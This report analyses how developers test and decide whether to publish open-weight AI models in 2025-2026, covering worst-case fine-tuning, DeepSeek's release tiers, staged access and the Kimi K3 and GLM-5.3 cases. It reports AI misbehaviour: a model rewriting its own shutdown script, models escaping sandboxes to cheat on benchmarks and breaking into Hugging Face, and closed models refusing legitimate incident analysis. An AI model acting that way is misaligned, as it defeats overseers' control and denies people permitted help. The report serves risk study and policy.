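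OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for what would count as High, but did not disclose them or explain its reasoning. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to take OpenAI's word that o3 was safely below the High thresholds.

### Stronger models since, and what testers did with them

The finding about gpt-oss applies to a model that could not complete any simulated attack. The open-weight models of 2026 can do much more. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in the joint British and American government test, and K3.1 Pro is better still. Most of the public results for these models come from outside testers, such as AISI and FAR.AI, who tested them as released or with jailbreaks. These results show what an attacker can do on the first day but are a poor guide to what a well-funded team could do after a month of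 training.

Thinking Machines did run a worst-case test on its own models. It released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company would publish the weights of a smaller version after testing, and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives July 30 as the date of that release.

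The company tested both models in three ways. First, its own staff tested whether the models had dangerous knowledge and could use it, then how they handled ordinary misuse, and then how they responded to harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. They paired each harmful prompt with a similar but harmless one. Second, outside organisations looked for problems before release. Third, staff fine-tuned variants of the models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through the tests on weapons and hacking.

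| Outside organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that would break the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking capabilities |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

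Thinking Machines reports that the compliant variants gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It says the outside testers found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what those models already allowed. The company also considered whether Inkling might make an existing danger easier to reach because it handles images and audio and is easy to customise, which a comparison of test scores alone would miss.

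The company published Inkling's refusal scores, including 78.0% on adversarial FORTRESS prompts, and its scores on many tests of general ability. It did not publish scores for the compliant variants, name the open-weight models it compared them with on dangerous tasks, or say how much compute the fine-tuning took. It describes training the variants to comply but mentions no further training in biology or hacking, which was the most demanding part of OpenAI's study. Readers can't check the finding, though it is plausible because Inkling trails GLM-5.2 on most of the published tests of general ability.

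### How worst-case tests go wrong

The most common fault is weak elicitation. A test can only show that a model failed under the conditions the testers tried, and a disappointing score after fine-tuning may mean that the model can do no better or that the training was poor. Either could explain OpenAI's hacking result. OpenAI argues that gpt-oss had already had extensive practice with tools, so there was little left to gain, and the failure of its other methods supports this. But it admits that its training data contained no newly discovered real-world flaws and that it used simple software around the model. Earlier studies had improved hacking scores with software that kept track of progress and divided the work among several copies of a model. OpenAI also turned down one recommendation from reviewers, to let the model choose the best of several attempts across all the tests, expecting this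 to add little.

Test results often show signs of poor elicitation. If the compliant variant still refuses some requests, its refusals haven't been fully removed. If it fails because it misreads a tool's output, a better tool might raise its score. Tse and colleagues note that recent models also complicate testing because they increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

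The budget is easier to check, provided the developer states it. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost an estimated $200, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with thousands of times that budget. Testers have to choose the data, learning rates and length of training in advance, and may choose too cautiously. If a graph of dangerous capability against training steps is still rising at the end, they stopped too soon.

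Because altered copies spread, Tse and colleagues would have testers set the budget with resources like those of an AI company in mind, not just those of ordinary users or skilled developers. Whoever alters the model need not be malicious. METR gives an example that OpenAI's review did not cover: a biology start-up retrains an open-weight model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result.

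Comparison models go out of date quickly. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, too late for SecureBio's comparison. OpenAI included them in its own comparison, where they performed about as well as fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek, the release would have looked riskier than it was.

A comparison with closed models also becomes less reassuring as those models improve. In 2025, it was reassuring to find that an open-weight model was below o3, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability. By April 2026, pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off had exceeded every human expert score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. A new open-weight model could now be well below the best closed model and still be dangerous. Developers therefore need a fixed standard as well as a comparison.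 Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could otherwise reach High capability without any single one standing out.

Benchmarks can also miss what an attacker would have to do. Most of OpenAI's biology tests consist of harmless questions about steps that are also difficult in weapons work. They involve no laboratory work, and gpt-oss can't look at a photograph of a failed culture. High scores on short hacking puzzles coincided with complete failure on simulated networks. There is reason not to rely on an easy test when models score much lower on realistic ones, or when every model does well on it. Trials that measure whether novices achieve more with the model than without it would be better evidence, though they are slow and expensive.

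Even a good test result depends on the tools available at the time. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) shows that people can make an open-weight model more capable of harm by training it on harmless answers from a stronger closed model, so every new closed model may make existing open models more capable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* discusses a related problem with Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. Researchers partly restored the missing capability by fine-tuning. That used to require experience in computational biology, but AI coding assistants are lowering the requirement. If testers repeat an old test on the same weights with new tools and get a higher score, the original estimate is out of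 date. The developer can still take the increase into account when it sets the limit for its next release.

### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a rough comparison of nine companies. A panel of seven experts graded each company's risk assessment on six indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the quality of elicitation, trials with human participants and independent review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared the top grade, a C+. The table combines these grades with what developers of open-weight models have disclosed about particular releases or their general practice.

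| Developer | Disclosed about testing | Index grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss, 2025) | Method and results of worst-case fine-tuning, and its response to outside reviewers; no thresholds for High | C+ |
| Thinking Machines (Inkling) | Types of test, outside testers and refusal scores; no scores for compliant variants | Not graded |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Exploit scores with and without data filtering, on an unpublished test | Not graded |
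| Tencent (Hy4) | A system card with methods, results and known risks, released with the weights | Not graded |
| Meta | A safety framework with details of how it identifies risks | D+ |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.3) | That vetted security partners tested the model before the weights came out | F |
| DeepSeek | A rule that models be tested without guardrails; no full safety framework | F |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | More about misaligned behaviour than other Chinese developers; no full safety framework | F |
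| Mistral | No full safety framework | F |

The grades apply to whole companies, so OpenAI's C+ depends heavily on tests of its closed models. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the release of Inkling, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Hy4. It relied on public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would still get a low grade. The institute also cautions that Chinese companies are subject to binding rules and government standards, which may partly explain why they publish fewer voluntary commitments.

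Z.ai's position has changed most since then. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, jointly published the framework by Tse and colleagues. Z.ai has now endorsed worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step, so readers of its next model card will probably look for the results.

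## Deciding whether the weights may be published

Once testers have measured what a model can do without its refusals, the developer has to decide whether the model is too dangerous to publish. Some developers compare it with existing open-weight models, and some compare it with the best closed models. A third approach is to set a fixed level of danger that no published model may reach.

One company may publish weights that another, under different rules, would withhold. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example. Anthropic had flagged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Such benchmarks are weak evidence of whether a model can help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally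 dangerous, but the companies had no shared standard for checking.

### DeepSeek's policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risks. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), published by the Chinese technology site Zhidx, gives the fullest account. DeepSeek promises to keep publishing weights, but not necessarily those of every model. It approves hosted access and downloadable weights separately, so a model can be approved for hosted access but not for download.

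The document's status is uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reported on December 4 that the file was no longer on DeepSeek's website, and described its contents from copies others had saved. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), published a day later, still treats the policy as current and doesn't mention the removal. DeepSeek may have removed the file to correct it or because it was reconsidering the policy. Unless the company restores it, outsiders have no official text to hold the company to.

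The policy covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, especially on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological harm**, where a model might make it easier to design, obtain or use a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large numbers of people or sways important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control**, which 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, describes as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It includes models that copy or improve themselves, seek power or resist changes to their goals.

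In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that has the tendency, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but offers much less reassurance about a downloadable one, because anyone with the weights can train a new tendency into it.

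DeepSeek then places the model at one of three levels in each area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models.

| Level | The model's position in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict mitigation, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
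| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek judges each risk area separately, so if a model is L1 in three areas and L3 in hacking, the company has to apply the L3 conditions to hacking. At L2, it also prefers mitigations that keep working after release, which favours data filtering over output filters.

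A red-line analysis estimates how close the model comes to a level of danger DeepSeek won't accept. The safety margin is the distance that remains after accounting for the company's mitigations. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek based its red lines on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five red lines across the four areas, and each combines a deployment environment, a source of threat and a capability that would make the harm possible. They add an absolute standard to an otherwise relative policy, but only from L2 upwards.

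DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). They come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases. That separation is sensible, but the committee itself includes people from the teams that built the model and want to launch it.

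DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each release that lists the risks it assessed, summarizes the results, including those of outside tests, and gives its reasons for publishing. However, ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Readers of a model card could therefore learn that an L3 model had a sufficient margin without learning how large the margin was.

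### What the test without guardrails leaves out

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release without service-level safeguards. Concordia AI's evaluation of an updated V4-Pro, done at DeepSeek's request and published on November 25, shows how much those safeguards can matter. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters active.

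Switching off the filters is still a much weaker test than worst-case fine-tuning, because the trained refusals remain in the weights. If DeepSeek's evaluators remove only the outer guardrails, a capable model could score low by refusing, as gpt-oss-120b did in biology before OpenAI trained its refusals away. DeepSeek would then assign the capable model to L1, the level with the fewest conditions. The policy would be considerably stronger if DeepSeek assigned levels after training the refusals away.

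### Three other rules

Thinking Machines applied a marginal-risk rule to Inkling, comparing it with existing open-weight models. The argument for such a rule is that an attacker gains nothing from a new model if a better one is already free to download, while keeping the new model private denies everyone else its benefits.

Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models instead, because it wanted to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability across all models. This comparison allows a much larger increase in ability than a marginal-risk rule does, because a new model can be far better than every other open-weight model and still trail the closed ones. The reasoning is that defenders have already had time to prepare for attacks of that quality. But closed providers can monitor and ban users, so an ability that is tolerable in a hosted model may do more harm in one that anyone can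 download.

Özcan and colleagues would base the decision on demonstrated safety and leave most models open to all. For frontier models that exceed defined safety thresholds but have clear scientific value, developers could offer downloads to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox without getting its weights. Özcan and colleagues also recognize that some models may be too capable for any form of open access to be safe. Ideally, government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology, so that companies would not set their own limits.

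The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly argues that governments should judge the risk of Chinese AI by what the systems can do, not just by how far behind they are. DeepSeek's red lines and OpenAI's "High" capability threshold are attempts at such an absolute standard. Setting one means deciding how much capability is too much, which is harder than ranking models on a test.

### Three candidates under each rule

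Suppose the best open-weight model scores 54 on a test of dangerous capability and the best closed model scores 76. Three developers want to publish models that score 50, 60 and 78.

Two of the rules need thresholds that their proponents have not supplied. For the marginal-risk rule, we assume that an increase of up to 6 points over the best open-weight model is too small to matter. For the tiers in *Beyond the Binary*, we assume that vetted access begins at 55 points and that no open access is safe at 75 or above.

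| Rule | Scores 50 | Scores 60 | Scores 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's levels | L1: publish after the standard assessment | L2: publish if the model meets the extra conditions | L3: publish only with a documented safety margin |
| Marginal risk | Publish | Publish, at the limit of the allowance | Keep private |
| Moonshot's aim | Publish | Publish | Keep private |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Publish | Vetted researchers only | Perhaps no access |

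The rules give the same result for the weakest model and differ most on the middle one. DeepSeek is stricter than Moonshot about a model that scores 60, since it also requires a red-line analysis and a committee vote. DeepSeek may be more lenient about a model that scores 78, because a model can beat every closed model on a test and still be far from enabling serious harm. DeepSeek could publish such a model, but Moonshot's aim would rule it out.

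Which tier a model falls into depends entirely on the thresholds. If vetted access began at 45, the model that scores 50 would be restricted to approved researchers while a better one remained available to everyone. The restriction would inconvenience honest users and protect almost no one. This is the best argument for taking existing models into account. If the threshold were 80, all three models could be published, however much they added to what was already available.

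Real scores are also less precise than the example suggests. On a test of 100 independent tasks, a model that succeeds 54% of the time will usually score between 44 and 64, so one run would not reliably distinguish it from the models that score 50 and 60. Testers can narrow the range by using more tasks or repeating the test. A cautious developer would also treat a candidate just below a boundary as if it were above it.

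A small difference in score could have changed Kimi K3.1 Pro's level under DeepSeek's rule. On Moonshot's own exploit test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored above the filtered version of K3.1 Pro and below the unfiltered one. If V4.1-Flash was the best open-weight model on that test, the rule would have put the filtered version at L1 and the unfiltered version at L2 or higher. If the test had only 21 tasks, each version was one task away from the boundary.

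The boundaries also move when other companies release models. If a closed developer launches a model that scores 85, the candidate at 78 drops from L3 to L2 without any change to its weights. If a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 62, the candidate at 60 drops to L1. Some of this is reasonable, since a delay gives defenders time to prepare. But the least careful developer can also lower the requirements for everyone else by publishing first.

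### How small increases add up

The marginal-risk rule has a more serious problem. Suppose five developers publish models in turn, each scoring 6 points higher than the best open-weight model at the time.

| Release | Score | Increase over the previous best | Total increase since 54 | DeepSeek's level if the best closed model stays at 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 6 | L2 |
| 2 | 66 | 6 | 12 | L2 |
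| 3 | 72 | 6 | 18 | L2 |
| 4 | 78 | 6 | 24 | L3 |
| 5 | 84 | 6 | 30 | L3 |

Each release passes the marginal test, which allows an increase of 6 points, but together the releases raise the score from 54 to 84. The last model would have failed by a wide margin if a developer had tried to publish it at the start. This can happen without bad faith, because each developer correctly reports that its own model adds little.

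A comparison with closed models may not stop the increase either. If the best closed model also gains 6 points after each release, it will be at 100 when the fifth open-weight model comes out at 84. The open-weight models stay 16 points behind, so all five are L2 and none conflicts with Moonshot's aim. Only a fixed limit will stop the increase. With a ceiling of 75, for example, the fourth model fails.

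Harm may not rise evenly with the score. An intruder who completes 28 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack still doesn't reach the goal, so an increase that lets a model finish the attack matters far more than an equal increase earlier on. One of the five releases could therefore cause most of the harm while looking no different from the others in the table.

Supporters of the marginal test have two good replies. First, a developer controls only its own release, so keeping a model private changes little if a comparable one will be available next month anyway. Second, defenders improve too. DeepSeek argues that open weights let security teams run models locally and help the open-source community build safety tools. If defences improve as quickly as attacks, a 30-point rise on a test of attacking ability need not mean more successful attacks.

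The first reply is persuasive for one company but not for the industry. If every developer relies on it, the total keeps rising and no one is responsible, so developers have a reason to agree on a common limit. *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, an essay from July 2026, considers two possibilities. Open-weight models might keep improving just behind the frontier and make American companies' precautions pointless, or China might become reluctant to release models once they are truly dangerous. The measures that Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek took that autumn are some evidence for the second. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba has also announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of its advanced models.

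The second reply holds better in some fields than in others. A software company can use a model to find a flaw, fix it and send customers the update within days, although many organisations install updates late. In biology, a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and produce, so releasing a more capable model could put defenders behind for a long time.

A developer can keep the marginal test and also track cumulative risk. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. This would address the problem if the company set a limit on the cumulative figure. A developer could also take the simple step of comparing every new model with a baseline from a fixed date. In the example, the second release would then show an increase of 12 points and fail the test.

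### The dispute of July 2026

The dispute over open weights became industry-wide in July 2026. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting the open-weight ecosystem. Google and OpenAI joined them the following weekend, though both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia then launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include Thinking Machines and SpaceXAI, to call for open research and for regulation that treats open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

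The strongest argument for the letter's side is that defenders may need open models in an emergency. That month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse records of the attack because of security concerns, so the company used open models on its own machines. Nvidia argues that defenders who can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI themselves are slower to respond when speed matters most.

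Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because their developers can't revoke or update the weights after release. This is the strongest objection, because it holds even if most releases turn out well. A company can later publish a model it wrongly kept private, but it can't take back one it wrongly published, and the tests it relied on may have missed something.

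The Hugging Face attack, which Axios presents as a test of Amodei's argument, is poor evidence that open weights are the problem. The attacking models were OpenAI's own, and OpenAI still controlled their weights. The attack does show that AI models can break into a real company's systems, and such attacks would be harder to contain if anyone could download the models.

The attack supports keeping capable open models available to defenders more strongly than it supports publishing a model that is much better at attacking. Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack logs and wouldn't refuse to, and existing open-weight models were good enough. Closed providers could also set up access for verified security teams, although a victim that hasn't enrolled in advance may lose time.

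Both sides have money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control. Their positions are closer than the list of signatures suggests. Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, and says that the world needs closed models too. Amodei's objection grows stronger as models become more capable, so it has little force against small or weak ones. The two sides still disagree about whether developers should stop publishing weights at some level of capability, and who should set that level.

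### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, would therefore exceed this threshold after about 16 trillion tokens.

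Developers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if the model has systemic risk. A developer that places such a model on the EU market must:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it
- evaluate the model, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests
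- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities.

Most of this work has to begin before release, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to publish. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this would not affect copies already downloaded.

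A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. A company that builds a product on someone else's weights can also have duties. ChinaTechNews suggests that organisations subject to the Act may still need to test DeepSeek's models independently before using them in high-risk applications.

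China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

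That could change. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source while keeping AI secure and controllable, and Webster reads this as a balance the government has not yet settled. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the state already monitors the online platforms they would need to reach many people. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for one.

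China's draft export controls of October 2026 add further uncertainty for Chinese developers. The draft is not binding until the government adopts it, but if the final version treats posting weights on a public website as an export, a developer may need the state's permission as well as its own committee's to release them.

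## Opening access in stages, from hosted service to download

Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk, so it published only a small version at first. It watched for misuse while it published larger versions in May and August, and released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Every version was a download, so OpenAI could cancel later releases but couldn't withdraw a version it had already published. Developers today can begin with hosted access, which they can withdraw. Three leading open-weight models of 2026 went from hosted launch to published weights in about two weeks or less, compared with nearly nine months for GPT-2's staged release.

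### What each stage is for

Thinking Machines proposes that a developer widen access only when the evidence supports it, and always choose the most open option the evidence allows. It describes several kinds of access, but a model need not go through all of them or reach the last.

| Kind of access | What it can teach | What the provider can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, for vetted defenders | Which flaws the model finds in real software, and how long repairs take | Any account, or the whole programme |
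| Hosted and monitored, for the public | How people try to misuse the model, and which filters and refusals fail | Requests, accounts and faulty versions |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers can make of the model once they can retrain it | Training jobs and the altered copies, which stay on the provider's machines |
| Inside access, for vetted researchers | How the safeguards work internally, and how they break | Further access, unless a researcher already has a copy |
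| Public weights | What everyone else does with the model | Only the provider's own service and future releases |

Early access gives defenders a head start. Thinking Machines compares it to responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Its example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic let a small group of trusted organisations use Claude Mythos Preview before the public could. The drawback is that somebody has to choose which defenders get access, and a small security team or a volunteer programmer may be left out.

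Monitored public access shows how a large number of people use the model while the provider can still respond. It reveals less about serious attackers, who know that the provider is watching. If the provider has announced a release date for the weights, attackers can avoid the monitoring by waiting until then.

Hosted fine-tuning is the closest a provider can come to testing the effects of a download before releasing the weights. Customers train the model on their own data and can weaken its refusals in the process, but the provider keeps the weights and can monitor use, keep its filters running and cut off access. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access. It also sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this stage. Still, defenders do benefit from fine-tuning. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge,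 run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities.

Researchers who study safeguards often need to inspect the model's internals. Thinking Machines points out that outsiders learned how shallow refusals are only because they could experiment on open weights, and it compares such work to crash-testing cars. A provider can let researchers work on its own machines or send them a copy of the weights. A copy is more convenient, but if one researcher leaks it, the model is public.

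A provider loses control of a model within days of publishing its weights. By September 2, about a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, people had downloaded it 94,403 times and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash 441,348 times, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze. Others had already made and shared compressed versions.

Thinking Machines admits that its proposal is a high-level framework, not yet a standard developers could apply. It has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what change in capability should halt the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promises a more detailed framework that will include stop conditions. Without such conditions, a developer can complete every stage and publish the weights on schedule regardless of what it has learned.

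### Kimi K3: an assessment four days before the download

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) both report that it met that deadline.

In between, on July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability, at most a week after the public launch. NIST calls the results preliminary and says the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a selection of their tests.

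One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability and earns credit for each milestone on the way to a complete attack, so it can get a respectable score without completing any attacks. It must first reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and write memory at will, then take control of the program's execution, and finally run code of its choice.

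The other test was "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network. The model started with a foothold there and had up to 100 million tokens per attempt to work through 32 steps across four subnetworks.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran its own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
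| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was clearly worse at hacking than the closed frontier models but clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. NIST concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route to the goal, so a real network would usually be harder to attack. The institutes' estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

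The closed models' scores come from versions the public doesn't get, with the outer safeguards off. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In July, then, an ordinary customer could use K3's full hacking ability but would have run into filters on a stronger closed model.

This makes the move from hosted access to download seem a smaller change for K3 than it might be for another model. Downloading the weights put users beyond Moonshot's logs and its power to close accounts, but it removed little protection from refusals, which had stopped almost no attacks in these tests.

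Moonshot had announced the release date before the institutes reported, and it released the weights on schedule four days after their report. The assessment gave defenders a rough idea of what to expect, but nothing suggests that it affected whether Moonshot released the weights.

Constantin reports that K3 also drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up the answers to a benchmark. The sandbox was meant to keep the model off the open internet. Moonshot could respond in its own service and in the next version of the model, but it could not change the copies of K3 that people had been downloading since July.

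### GLM-5.3: a delay for safety

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen, of Reuters, that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. (Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a detached observer.)

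According to Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement comes from post-training. Z.ai had included exercises in finding vulnerabilities and expected the model to get better at that. The company was surprised by how quickly the model also learned to plan a complete attack from several separate steps.

Reports differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during the delay. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) says it was available on launch day through Z.ai's subscription for programmers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a tiered programme that gave only selected security partners access in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, in what it called a "trusted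 access" programme. This probably explains the difference: subscribers would have had a restricted version of the service and partners a fuller one.

Z.ai was open about the model's ability. It published results on three tests, which run from finding a flaw to completing an attack.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and triggering them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
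| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, although exploitation was where it had improved most. The comparison is approximate. noze points out that Z.ai doesn't list the closed models among those it tested on ExploitGym, so their figures probably come from elsewhere. Z.ai also adjusted the hours on that test using each model's typical output speed, so they aren't clock time. The model card published with the weights, also titled *GLM-5.3*, lists the Mythos 5 scores under Fable 5, the public version of the same model.

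Z.ai also reported that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, in work with Chinese security teams since GLM-5.2. Experts reviewed the results and removed duplicates before the count. The oldest vulnerability was about 40 years old. In its documentation, Z.ai rates 1,097 of them medium to high in severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical.

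The company opened a public ledger of these flaws. When noze read it on August 18, it listed 53 as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo. noze adds in that earlier article, also called *GLM-5.3*, that the security firm Clouditera had submitted 1,364 of the findings and a Tsinghua University laboratory another 325. The total therefore measures what a large disclosure programme achieved with the help of AI, not what GLM-5.3 could do by itself in two weeks.

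### What Z.ai hardened, and whether it lasts

Z.ai said it would use the delay to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen list the protections the company described at launch: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai meant them to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching security or testing a system with permission.

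Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the download. The trusted access programme doesn't carry over either. Z.ai can check who uses the sensitive functions on its own service, but if the weights contain the same skills, anyone with a copy can use them without verification. Axios reports that the company acknowledged in a post on X on the day of the launch that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

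*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the result as temporary guardrails and contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. It also reports that vetted security partners took part in the two-week safety evaluation.

It is much harder to establish what the partners found and what Z.ai changed as a result. The model card has a long table of scores in coding, hacking and office work but no refusal rates, jailbreak results or tests after fine-tuning. Its hacking scores are identical to those Z.ai gave at launch, so either the hardening didn't change the model's hacking ability or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests on the version it released. Cornelißen (2026) concludes in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

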